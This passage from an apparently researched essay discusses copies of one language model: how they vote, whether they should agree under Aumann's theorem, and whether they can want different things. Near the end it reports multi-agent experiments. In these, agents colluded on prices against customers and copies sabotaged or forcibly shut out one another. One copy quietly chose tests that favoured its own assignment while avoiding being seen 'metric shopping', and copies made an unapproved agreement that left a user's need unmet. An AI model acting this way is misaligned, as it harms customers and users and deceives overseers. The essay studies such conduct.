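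That panel nevertheless outperformed all of its members, so voting can help even when n_eff is low. Whether a vote beats the best member also depends on how good that member is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when 15 models answered questions about Colombian law, their majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which made it harder for a vote to identify the correct answer.

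A second drawback of mixing is that adding a different model often means adding a worse one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, using a method in which one further model, the aggregator, combines several responses into a final answer. The mixed version used responses from six different models, while the other version, Self-MoA, used six responses from the strongest of those models. With the same aggregator, Self-MoA scored 65.7 and the mixture scored 59.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. The strongest model alone had scored 53.1 and the weakest 25.4, so the mixture gained variety but lost considerable quality.

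Li and colleagues did find cases where mixing models helped. One test combined general knowledge, code and mathematics, and a different model was best at each. Two of the 13 mixtures beat repeated samples from the best all-round model, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. In another experiment, they combined 30 answers from one model. Adding a second model of similar ability raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

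This helps to explain why Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) viewed mixing more favourably in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They combined three models of similar size and also varied the agents' prompts and tools. Across seven benchmarks, two agents that differed in these ways could match or beat 16 identical ones. A mixed panel is a good choice if its members are about equally capable and fail on different questions, but otherwise it can do worse than copies of one strong model.

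### Random variation and differences of outlook

None of these measurements shows that any copy has a viewpoint of its own. To test for that, an experimenter has to erase the answers and ask again, as with the 2–1 split over streaming. Suppose ten copies split 7–3 in favor of streaming. If the three dissenters had a settled objection, the same three would dissent the second time. But copies with the same weights and the same context all have the same chance of answering "stream". If that chance is 70%, the probability that those three and no others dissent again is 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 1 in 450.

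A stable difference of outlook would also affect a copy's answers to related questions. For example, a copy that opposed streaming because it cared more about equality than the others did should also be more likely than they are to oppose selective admissions. If it opposed streaming only because of the random draw, it should be no more likely than the others to oppose selective admissions, provided it answers that question from a fresh context.

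A mixed panel can have stable differences. Kohli's judges ran at temperature 0, so most of the splits between them would recur if they judged the same sentences again. But n_eff, the number of effective votes, doesn't measure whether splits are stable or random. When Begin and colleagues raised Llama's temperature from 0.7 to 1.5, the correlation between copies fell from 0.65 to 0.21, and ten copies went from about 1.5 effective votes to 3.4. Each copy's accuracy also dropped, from about 70% to 62%. The correlation fell because the copies were making more random mistakes, not because they had acquired new perspectives on the questions.

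A random draw can still have lasting effects, because a copy's answer and reasons stay in its context. But the resulting difference may disappear once the copies communicate. Even in a panel of seven different models, Shu found that the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of reading each other's verdicts and reasons.

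## Should rational copies with the same starting beliefs end up agreeing?

There is an old argument that good reasoners ought to end up agreeing, so near-unanimity after one exchange does not necessarily mean that a panel's members gave in too easily. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who started with the same beliefs cannot openly give different probabilities to a claim, even if each has evidence the other has never seen. The result applies to claims of fact, such as whether streaming would lower the test scores of the weakest pupils, but not to differences in goals.

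### The agreement theorem

Aumann's model starts with a list of states, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Exactly one is true. A prior gives each state a probability before any evidence comes in, and two agents have a common prior if they start with the same probabilities. Each agent also has an information partition, which divides the states into groups called cells. The agent learns from its evidence which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell is true. If A is the set of states in which some claim is true, and C is the agent's cell that contains the true state, the agent's posterior for the claim is the probability of A given C, or p(A ∩ C)/p(C).

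Something is common knowledge if both agents know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. For example, an event becomes common knowledge if it happens in front of both agents while each can see the other watching. According to the theorem, if two agents have a common prior and their posteriors for A are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

The proof builds a set of states, P. It starts with the true state and adds every state that agent 1 cannot rule out, then every state that agent 2 could not rule out if any of those were true, and keeps alternating between the agents until there is nothing left to add. P then consists of whole cells of agent 1's partition, and also of whole cells of agent 2's. A claim is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in P. Agent 1's posterior is common knowledge, so it has the same value, q₁, in each of agent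 1's cells within P. For each such cell C, p(A ∩ C) = q₁p(C). Adding these equations over all the cells gives p(A ∩ P) = q₁p(P), so q₁ is the probability of A given P. The same steps show that agent 2's posterior, q₂, is also the probability of A given P, so q₁ = q₂.

The same reasoning applies to pupils in a school. If a third of every class is left-handed, so is a third of the school. Nobody could then sort all the pupils into sports teams that were each half left-handed.

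Common knowledge is a stronger condition than each agent knowing the other's posterior, as Aumann shows with an example that has four equally likely states. Agent 1 can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and agent 2 can tell whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. A claim is true in states 1 and 4, and the actual state is 1. Agent 1's posterior for the claim is 1/2, agent 2's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But these posteriors are not common knowledge, because agent 2 thinks the state might be 3, in which case agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

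The disagreement ends if the agents tell each other their numbers. When agent 2 says 1/3, both can rule out state 4. If the true state were 3, agent 1 would then say 0. Agent 1 says 1/2 instead, so agent 2 can rule out state 3 and also moves to 1/2.

### Why copies look like ideal candidates

People probably do not have a common prior. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. But in *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this is a poor way to understand human disagreement. Sunday school lessons, for example, to some extent give five-year-olds their priors, rather than updating a shared prior over all possible religions. Aaronson concludes that we should not treat agents as if they start out identical and differ only in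 their later experiences.

Harsanyi's idea that every difference in the probabilities people assign comes from a difference in their information is controversial. But it nearly describes how copies of one program work, because they share their weights and differ only in their contexts.

### Agreement by conversation

Agents can create common knowledge of each other's posteriors by talking, so they don't need to start with it. Suppose a server has crashed from one of nine equally likely causes, and only causes 3 and 4 are database faults. Copy 1 has a log that shows whether the cause is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Copy 2's log shows whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Each copy knows the possible results in the other's log, but not the actual one. The true cause is number 1. In each round, both copies simultaneously announce their probability of a database fault.

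| Round | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Causes still possible after the announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |

In round 1, copy 1 would have said 0 if its log had shown {7, 8, 9}, and copy 2 would have said 0 for anything other than {1, 2, 3, 4}. Both copies can therefore rule out causes 5 to 9. If the cause were 4, copy 1 would now know it and would say 1 in round 2. It repeats 1/3, which rules out cause 4. Copy 2 also repeats its answer in round 2, because it has not yet heard copy 1's second answer, and then moves to 1/3 in round 3. If the copies took turns instead, copy 2 would change its answer the second time it spoke.

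Copy 1 persuaded copy 2 just by repeating "1/3". Copy 1 had heard copy 2's number before repeating its own, so the second "1/3" carried information that the first did not, though someone reading the transcript might take the repetition for stubbornness.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that when there are finitely many states, such a conversation always reaches agreement in a finite number of steps. That number can be arbitrarily large, and the two agents may keep repeating different probabilities until one suddenly switches to the other's. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) showed that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, except that if either agent says 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. For example, two perfect reasoners might each say 1/4 twice and then both move to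 3/4. Copies that disagree for five rounds may therefore still be rational and share a prior, and copies that agree may still change their minds.

Reaching agreement can be slow, partly because a probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. In an example from Aumann, two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Someone who then sees a single toss land heads will give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so will someone who sees three heads in four tosses. If one person says 2/3 and the other says 1/3, and both know that each saw one toss, they will settle on 1/2 immediately. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, they may need several more exchanges.

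### How much talk is enough

Aaronson found that approximate agreement does not take the absurdly long conversation he had suspected agreement might require. Two agents who take turns announcing their current estimates need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring those estimates within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For example, they need at most 64 messages to get within 25 percentage points of each other with a probability of at least 75%. The bound does not depend on how much the agents know, so it is the same for two copies whether each has read a page or a library.

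The proof tracks the square of an agent's estimate, averaged over all the states. An agent with more information gives more extreme estimates on average, which raises this figure. As long as there is at least a δ chance that the agents' estimates differ by more than ε, each message raises the figure by more than δε². Because estimates lie between 0 and 1, the figure cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

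Aaronson extended the result to N agents who can each message only certain others. They need on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the greatest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another. The bound is therefore much smaller for a group whose members can all message each other directly than for a long chain of the same size.

These guarantees use the agents' own prior to calculate the chance of success. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the agents may take much longer to agree, and what they agree on may still be wrong.

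The theory is also very different from how people argue. Suppose Bob thinks the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 is 5%, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they are rational, have a common prior and know this about each other, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she has no reason to expect it to be closer to his original 5%.

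### The theorem's hidden assumptions

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. The agents need common knowledge of which prior they share. They also need common knowledge that each of them updates it correctly, that an agent who knows something also knows that they know it, and that neither ever takes a falsehood as evidence. If the agents meet these standards but lack common knowledge that they do, they can openly disagree.

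In one of Lederman's examples, there are six equally likely states, and a claim is true in states 1 and 6. Arnheim can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, so he gives the claim a probability of 1/3 either way. Diotima can tell only whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. The true state is 1, and she correctly says 1/2. If she always updated correctly, she would say 1/4 in states 3 to 6, so Arnheim could infer from her 1/2 that the state was 1 or 2, and he would move to 1/2 as well. But in this example she would mistakenly say 1/2 in those states too, so Arnheim learns nothing from her answer and stays at 1/3. They keep disagreeing because Diotima would have made an error in other circumstances, even though she has made none here.

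A similar problem could affect language models. If a copy says it is "90% sure" no matter what its evidence is, other copies that know this will learn nothing from the number.

Lederman also describes two agents, Leo and Ulrich, who have common knowledge that they share a prior but no common knowledge of which prior it is. Both reason correctly, yet Leo openly gives a claim a probability of 2/3 while Ulrich openly gives it 1/2. Copies of a model could easily be in this position. A developer can tell all of them that they run on the same weights, but no copy can look through billions of weights and read off the probabilities they imply.

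Lederman admits that small examples like these feel artificial. They prove that a common prior and open announcements don't guarantee agreement, but they don't show that such failures happen often.

### Copies with limited time

The usual models also assume that agents know every logical consequence of what they know, which no real program does. Suppose two copies have to decide whether a 5,000-line program can crash. Both have the program's full code, which determines the answer, so neither has evidence that the other lacks. But one copy has time to read only the first half and finds nothing wrong, while the other starts with the second half and finds a suspicious loop. They can reasonably give different probabilities of a crash until they share their work.

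Aaronson showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal reasoners closely enough to reach approximate agreement. But his agents can call on one routine that samples possible states and another that calculates the right answer for any given state, which the copies reading the code cannot do. The number of calls also grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), an expression that already equals 262,144 for the loose standard that needs only 64 messages. Aaronson calls the method impractical, although he expects that someone could improve it.

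One copy can send its partial reasoning to another as text. Checking a suspected bug is usually quicker than searching for one, so if two copies disagree because they read different halves of the code, the disagreement should not last long. It could persist if checking the argument takes as long as finding it, as it may with a forecast that rests on hundreds of small judgments.

### Which copy am I?

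A copy may also be uncertain about which copy it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines self-locating beliefs as beliefs about one's own position in the world, as opposed to how the world is in itself. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2002) argues that if Dr. Evil learns that a duplicate of him now exists, he should think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate. By the same reasoning, ten copies with identical contexts should each assign a probability of 1/10 to being copy 3. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty with risk and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

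Copies can have different self-locating beliefs without disagreeing. Copy 3 may be sure that the sentence "I am copy 3" is true while copy 4 is sure it is false, even though they agree about which copy is which. *Agreement on anthropics* argues that Aumann's result should still apply once we allow for this. You and I need not be equally confident of being a blog's author, but we should agree on the chance that I am its author.

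However, Caie proves in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief* that Aumann's theorem fails for agents with self-locating beliefs, even on questions that are not about anyone's location. *Agreement on anthropics* traces one such failure to the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which an agent reasons as if it were a random member of some reference class, such as all agents of its own type. Agents with different reference classes can then disagree.

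Suppose a developer tosses a coin to choose between plan X, which has 2 coders and 8 reviewers, and plan Y, which has 8 coders and 2 reviewers. The developer then picks one coder and one reviewer at random and lets them talk. If the coder treats itself as a random coder, it had a 1/2 chance of being picked under plan X and a 1/8 chance under plan Y, so it gives plan X a probability of 80%. If the reviewer treats itself as a random reviewer, the same reasoning leads it to give plan X 20%. They have the same weights, follow the same rule and understand each other's calculations, but they still disagree about how the coin landed. If each treated itself as a random member of all ten copies, both would say 50%.

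This is a narrow exception to the theorem, because few of the questions developers give to copies depend on how many copies there are.

### Priors with a shared origin

Could two rational agents simply have different priors? Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that they cannot if they agree enough about where their priors came from. Hanson asks us to imagine an agent that does not yet know which priors it and others will receive. Its probabilities at that stage are its pre-prior. Its eventual prior should match what the pre-prior implies once the agent learns which priors everyone received. If q is agent 1's pre-prior, and p₁ and p₂ are the priors that the two agents receive, then for any event E

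q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Suppose agent 1 received prior P and agent 2 received P′. By the formula, agent 1's pre-prior gives E a probability of P(E) in this case, and P′(E) in the case where the priors were swapped. If agent 1 thinks E is equally likely in both cases, then P(E) = P′(E), so the priors do not differ on E. An agent can therefore keep an unusual prior only if it believes the process that produced that prior was connected to the truth about E.

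Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. They cannot attribute the disagreement to genes for different attitudes, because the size of the universe doesn't affect which genes people inherit. Likewise, a woman who learns that she is more optimistic than her sister because of chance differences in their genes has no reason to think her optimism is more accurate.

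Copies with the same weights have the same priors, but a developer can create something like different priors by giving them different instructions. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two copies must be optimistic about streaming and which must be pessimistic. The toss has no connection with what streaming does to pupils, so if both copies know how they got their roles, Hanson's argument implies that neither should let its role affect its probabilities. They could still argue for opposite sides, as lawyers do, without holding different beliefs.

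The argument also applies to models that are not exact copies. Two models trained on the same text from different random starting points will have different weights, but if they differ only by chance, neither has a reason to trust its own leanings more than the other's. The argument may not apply to models trained on different data, because one set may contain better evidence than the other.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses Wei Dai's objection, which describes a robot whose programmer tossed a coin to set its beliefs about coins. Depending on the toss, the robot gives coin flips a probability of 2/3 or 1/3. To satisfy Hanson's condition, it would have to treat the programmer's toss as evidence about all other coins, which is implausible. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* partly agrees with Hanson, finding something wrong with a robot that knows this history and keeps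 its belief. But the robot breaks no law of probability, it never had a pre-prior, and Hanson gives no method for correcting its beliefs.

A developer can remove an assigned role from a copy's instructions, run the copy again, and see what it says without the role, which isn't possible with the robot.

Aaronson gives a different reply to Hanson, arguing that Alice can calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior without being obliged to adopt it, and that her own prior is part of what makes her Alice. This may be a good defence of human disagreement, but it does little to justify disagreement between copies, because they share the same weights.

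### Does the theorem apply to language models?

In the undated draft *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Amir Konigsberg argues that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to language models, even though they seem to meet its conditions unusually well. Developers often assume that models trained on similar text have something like a common prior, but Konigsberg points out that this confuses the training data with the prior. A model's weights are the nearest thing it has to a prior, and two training runs on the same text with different random seeds produce different weights. This seems right, and it means that only copies with the same weights come close to having the common prior that the theorem requires.

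Konigsberg mainly objects that language models don't have the kind of beliefs Aumann's theorem requires. A model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, not to states of the world. It may write "the probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" because that is a likely sentence in the context, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7. When two copies receive the same prompt and answer differently, neither has private evidence, and the difference comes from sampling. Konigsberg calls this pseudo-disagreement and argues that it carries no information about the world.

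That describes the 2–1 split over streaming well, if the split came only from random draws. Aumann's agents announce their probabilities instead of drawing an answer at random, so identical agents with identical evidence would agree before communicating. The theorem also gives the dissenter no reason to adopt the majority's answer just because two draws went the other way. Real copies tend to converge after reading each other's answers, but when they have the same evidence from the start, that convergence is not an example of Aumann's result.

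But Konigsberg goes too far in treating the split as uninformative. One of the draft's own comparisons is with a thermometer, which tracks temperature without believing anything. We still learn about the temperature from its readings, and if two thermometers disagree, we should be less sure of either. Similarly, if a model is usually right on some type of question, its answers are evidence whether or not it has beliefs. A copy that learns another run gave the opposite answer has found out that its own answer was partly luck, so it should become less confident.

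Konigsberg's point about private evidence is also limited, because it applies only to copies with identical prompts. Two copies that have read different log files have different evidence about the world, so in the functional sense of belief they can disagree in much the way Aumann had in mind.

A more serious obstacle for such copies is inconsistency, which Konigsberg mentions but treats as secondary. A rational agent that gives a claim a probability of 70% must give its negation 30%. A language model may give contradictory answers when someone rephrases the question, so the copies may have no single set of probabilities to share. Two copies could disagree because one was asked whether a claim is true and the other whether it is false. Exchanging their probabilities might not resolve this, since neither copy follows the rules that the proof relies on.

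### What copies can still disagree about

Leaving aside the puzzles about self-location, by the theorem, copies cannot settle on different probabilities for a factual claim if they reason by the laws of probability, have common knowledge of this and of their shared prior, and keep announcing their probabilities to each other. Copies that don't communicate, or stop too soon, can disagree indefinitely, however rational they are.

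Copies can also agree without having used everything they know. Suppose two switches are each equally likely to be on or off, each copy can see only one of them, and both copies estimate the probability that the switches match. Whatever a copy sees, its estimate is 1/2. Both say 1/2 and never have a reason to change, although together they have enough information to know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such cases are rare, and a small change removes the problem here. If one switch is on 60% of the time and the other 70%, each copy can tell what the other saw from the probability it states, so both know the answer after one exchange.

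Copies that agree on how likely each possibility is can still pursue different ones. If two copies agree that a bug is 60% likely to be in one file and 40% likely to be in another, it makes sense for each to search a different file.

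## Can copies of one program want different things?

Two copies that search different files for the same bug have different tasks but the same goal, since each copy's goal is met if the other finds the bug. If the developer instead rewards only the copy that finds it, each has a reason to withhold a promising clue from the other, even though their code and their beliefs about the bug are as similar as before. "Want", like "believe" earlier, has only a functional sense here, as a way of predicting what a copy does.

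### Goals about the world and goals about their holder

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that copying an agent does not guarantee that the copy has the same final goals, because the indexical parts of the goals must match too. Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexical because what they refer to depends on who uses them, and where and when. The goal "I get the reward" refers to whichever copy has it, while "There is a bridge across the river" describes the same state of the world for every copy. If Bob is selfish, a copy of Bob will also be selfish, but it will care about itself rather than Bob.

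We can write a goal about the world as a function U(w) that scores each possible world w. Copies that share this function rank all worlds in the same order. A self-referring goal needs a second input, i, for the copy doing the scoring, so the function becomes U(w, i). Every copy still has the same function, but copy 1 sets i = 1 and copy 2 sets i = 2. In a world where only copy 1 has the reward, U(w, 1) = 1 and U(w, 2) = 0.

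Self-locating beliefs have the same structure as self-referring goals, but they rarely make copies disagree about the world. Two copies with self-referring goals can agree on every fact, including which is which, and still work against each other.

Two copies come into conflict only if their goals cannot both be met, and that depends partly on what each copy means by "I". Bostrom suggests that some copied minds might identify with all the copies made from the same original, and so not regard their own ending as a death. If every copy counts the whole group as "I", then "I get the reward" is a goal they share. Hao and Ho found that short training changes which deployments a model counts as itself, which suggests that developers could influence what "I" covers for a language model, or at least what the model says about it.

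### Goals that come from instructions

Copies of a language model also get goals from instructions in their contexts. If a developer tells one copy to cut a project's costs and another to improve the project's quality, the two have the same weights but different goals, and neither goal refers to the copy that holds it.

However, the tendency to follow instructions does refer to the copy that has it. Developers train models to follow the instructions in their own context, and each copy has a different context. The rule "do what my user wants" is therefore like "I get the reward", because identical copies that follow it will pursue different goals if their users want different things. Even copies that learned exactly the same things in training can come into conflict when two users make incompatible requests.

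### Superorganisms and copy clans

Much early thinking about copied minds concerned whole brain emulations, hypothetical software models that would reproduce the behaviour of particular human brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

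The argument is mainly economic. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and working at its best, run a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A group could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the most successful copies. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would resist both practices. If competition had pushed wages down to the cost of the computer time an emulation needs, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other emulations for hardware.

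Shulman writes that copies start with the motives of the saved version, but that different experiences might change their values. He proposes that copies accept deletion after a limited time, so that fresh copies of the saved state can replace them before their values drift. Some might accept this because they agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters more than personal identity. Others might accept it as soldiers accept the risk of dying for their country.

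Even an emulation that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to want them to share a goal. Suppose A is about to be copied twice, as B and C, and cares about both equally. A's wishes are most likely to come true if B and C each care about both equally too. A would therefore want to replace their self-referring goals with a shared one, although B and C might not want this if they started out selfish.

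With a language model, a developer can undo any drift in a copy's goals by restarting it with the original context. This kind of reset is routine, but the copy also loses anything useful it learned while working.

Bostrom builds on Shulman's argument and describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the coordination problems of human groups. Such a group is a superorganism because its members share a goal, not because they share an origin, so a thousand selfish copies of Bob would not qualify, while unrelated agents fully committed to one goal would. Creating a superorganism therefore requires a partial solution to the problem of controlling what an AI wants. Its makers must be able to give many agents the same goal, even if they can't give an agent any goal they choose.

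Bostrom also notes that clans have a disadvantage, because copies of one mind have a narrow range of talents. Training one copy in accounting and another in electrical engineering would help. But Bostrom notes elsewhere that the further an emulation develops from the state its makers tested, the less confident they can be that it is still reliable. So the training that makes copies more useful to each other may also make their loyalties harder to predict.

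In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy in which someone trains one emulation for a job and copies it a million times. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes his view that copy clans would be natural units for finance, legal liability and political representation. The review also describes a retirement plan in which thousands of copies pool their savings, and then all but one randomly chosen copy disappear. The plan would appeal to copies that saw the survivor as themselves but would be very bad for copies that each wanted to live.

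Hanson nevertheless expects less unity than Shulman does. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that when parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and that finding and correcting the changes could be expensive. Resetting every copy to a single version avoids that expense but slows innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what the copies have learned. The version that does best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist.

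Hanson also doubts that copies need to share values to work together. Before an emulation makes a copy, it could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including the copy's starting resources and an end to its life when it can no longer pay for computer time. Emulations would already need property rights to protect them from theft by other clans, so enforcing those rights within a clan would take little extra effort. Hanson accepts that copies with the same intensive training would find it easier to coordinate, but sees no reason for this to unite a whole civilization.

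Matching values do not guarantee good coordination either, as Hanson points out, and Anthropic's fantasy-game test supports this. The agents shared a project. In groups of 80, those running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, mostly avoided such conflicts by keeping to their own files, so they hardly worked together.

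### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, illustrates the difference between shared and self-referring goals. Two copies each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is copy 1's score and the second is copy 2's.

| | Copy 2 cooperates | Copy 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
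| Copy 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both copies want the highest total score, there is no dilemma, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other copy cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. But if each copy wants the highest score for itself, it does better by defecting whatever the other does, earning 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both copies then defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

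Identical code complicates this argument, because each copy's choice may be evidence of what the other will choose. Suppose that whichever option a copy picks, there is a probability q that the other picks the same. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects the following scores:

- from cooperating, 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q
- from defecting, 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, which means q > 5/7, or about 71%. At q = 0.9, for example, a copy expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. This way of reasoning is called evidential decision theory.

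Causal decision theorists reply that a copy should consider only what its choice causes. The copies choose separately, so neither can change what the other does. If the other copy cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore gains between 1 and 2 points, however alike the copies are. Causal decision theorists can accept that cooperating is evidence that the other copy will cooperate too, but they deny that this is a reason to cooperate.

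Evidential decision theorists point out that two copies reasoning their way would get 3 points each, while two causal reasoners would get only 1 each. Causal theorists reply that this shows it is better to be built to cooperate, not that it is better to cooperate once you can't affect the other copy's choice. The two sides can therefore agree that a developer who chooses how both copies will behave has a reason to make them cooperate, because the developer causes both choices.

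Sharing weights is not enough to make q high. If a copy knows that the model cooperates in exactly half of all runs, and the copies have separate random draws, its own choice gives it no information about the other's. Its choice is evidence only if it is unsure how often the model cooperates. Suppose it thinks the model is equally likely to cooperate 95% of the time or 5% of the time. Its own cooperation is then strong evidence that the model is the more cooperative one, and q is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.9.

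Different contexts can lower this figure. One copy may have read a message accusing the other of cheating, while the other has spent a week with a user who asked it to be generous. If they now choose alike only 60% of the time, a copy expects 1.8 points from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so even an evidential reasoner will defect. Suppose a common cause makes the copies choose alike in a fraction s of cases, and they match by chance in half of the rest. The probability q that they choose alike is then (1 + s)/2, and cooperation is better only if s is more than 3/7, or about 43%.

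Repeating the game gives causal reasoners a reason to cooperate too, because defecting now can affect what the other copy does later. Suppose each copy cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, and each round has probability d of being followed by another. Continued cooperation earns 3/(1 − d) points on average, while defecting at once earns 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is therefore at least as good if d is 1/2 or more. This is true even if the copies aren't alike.

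### Collusion and simultaneous defection

Anthropic tested games of this kind with groups of agents. In one, three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximize its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. In its simplest form, customers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they instead began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public listings board.

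Each agent's goal referred to itself, but the agents didn't fight because high prices benefited all of them, at the customers' expense. Hanson also warns, in another post on Overcoming Bias, that clans of copies would favour their own members inside firms and cities. He says modern economies suppressed strong family clans for similar reasons, and that future organizations would probably avoid relying too heavily on any one clan of copies. Anyone who hires several copies to compete or to check each other has the same reason for caution.

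In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the agents could communicate and cooperate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

In both games, the agents behaved alike. Similar copies are unlikely to exploit one another, but they could still all cooperate or all defect. A high q helps only if the copies take it into account or have some other reason to cooperate. The agents that defected together either did not take q into account or did not expect their choices to match.

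### Three copies and three programming languages

In another experiment, Anthropic gave the agents incompatible tasks, which neither game had done. It designed the test after seeing related behaviour in real use. Three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, were told to translate the same Python server software into different programming languages. The software ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and at first none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic observed them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

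The copies soon noticed that something kept undoing their work. With every model tested, they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- force, if one copy shut the others out
- passivity, if all but one refused to go on
- truce, if all the copies agreed to a resolution, such as standing down
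- not settled, if the conflict was still going on at the end

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, with dozens of conflicts unresolved for each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models reached a settlement within two hours.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one copy won by force before reversing what it had done and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative, since they can also take forceful action sooner.

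### Copies, instructions and truces

The copies wanted different languages because Anthropic had given them three conflicting requests. They had the same weights, so we have no reason to think the copy working on Rust had a lasting preference for it. If Anthropic had swapped two copies' requests before the start, those copies would probably have swapped sides.

But the instructions did not tell the copies to treat each other as enemies. Outcomes differed greatly between models given the same setup, so how the copies handled the conflict depended largely on the model. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do. A copy knows that it is undoing the others' work only because of an ordinary instruction. If it also knows that they are copies of itself, it can reasonably guess that the same is true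 of them.

The successful truces often started when the copies realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then apologized in notes, removed the harmful code they had written, explained the problem and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

Part of the conflict was therefore a factual mistake, which the copies could correct by communicating. Their instructions were still incompatible, because the server software could not be moved entirely into three languages at once. A copy that stands down and calls for a human may still have its original goal. The truce shows that the copies gave some other aim more weight than finishing the task, perhaps avoiding damage or leaving an unclear decision to the people in charge. All three may well have had that aim from the start,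 since they shared their training.

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter among themselves with a contest rather than a vote. They measured how well the software performed in each language and agreed that the winner would take over the project. The copy assigned to Rust was still pursuing its own instruction. It looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and it reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". When Rust won, the copies working on Go and TypeScript conceded and gave up what their instructions had asked for, which ended the conflict. But a user who needed the software in Go would have been left without it because the copies had made an agreement that no human had approved.

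## What happens to disagreement when copies read each other's answers?

The copies assigned to Rust, Go and TypeScript had different instructions, and exchanging notes could remove only some of the causes of their disagreement. Most experiments on copies that read each other's answers are simpler because every copy gets the same question and instructions. Any initial disagreement therefore comes from random sampling, and the experimenters can measure how it changes after the copies read each other's answers.

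### The debate procedure

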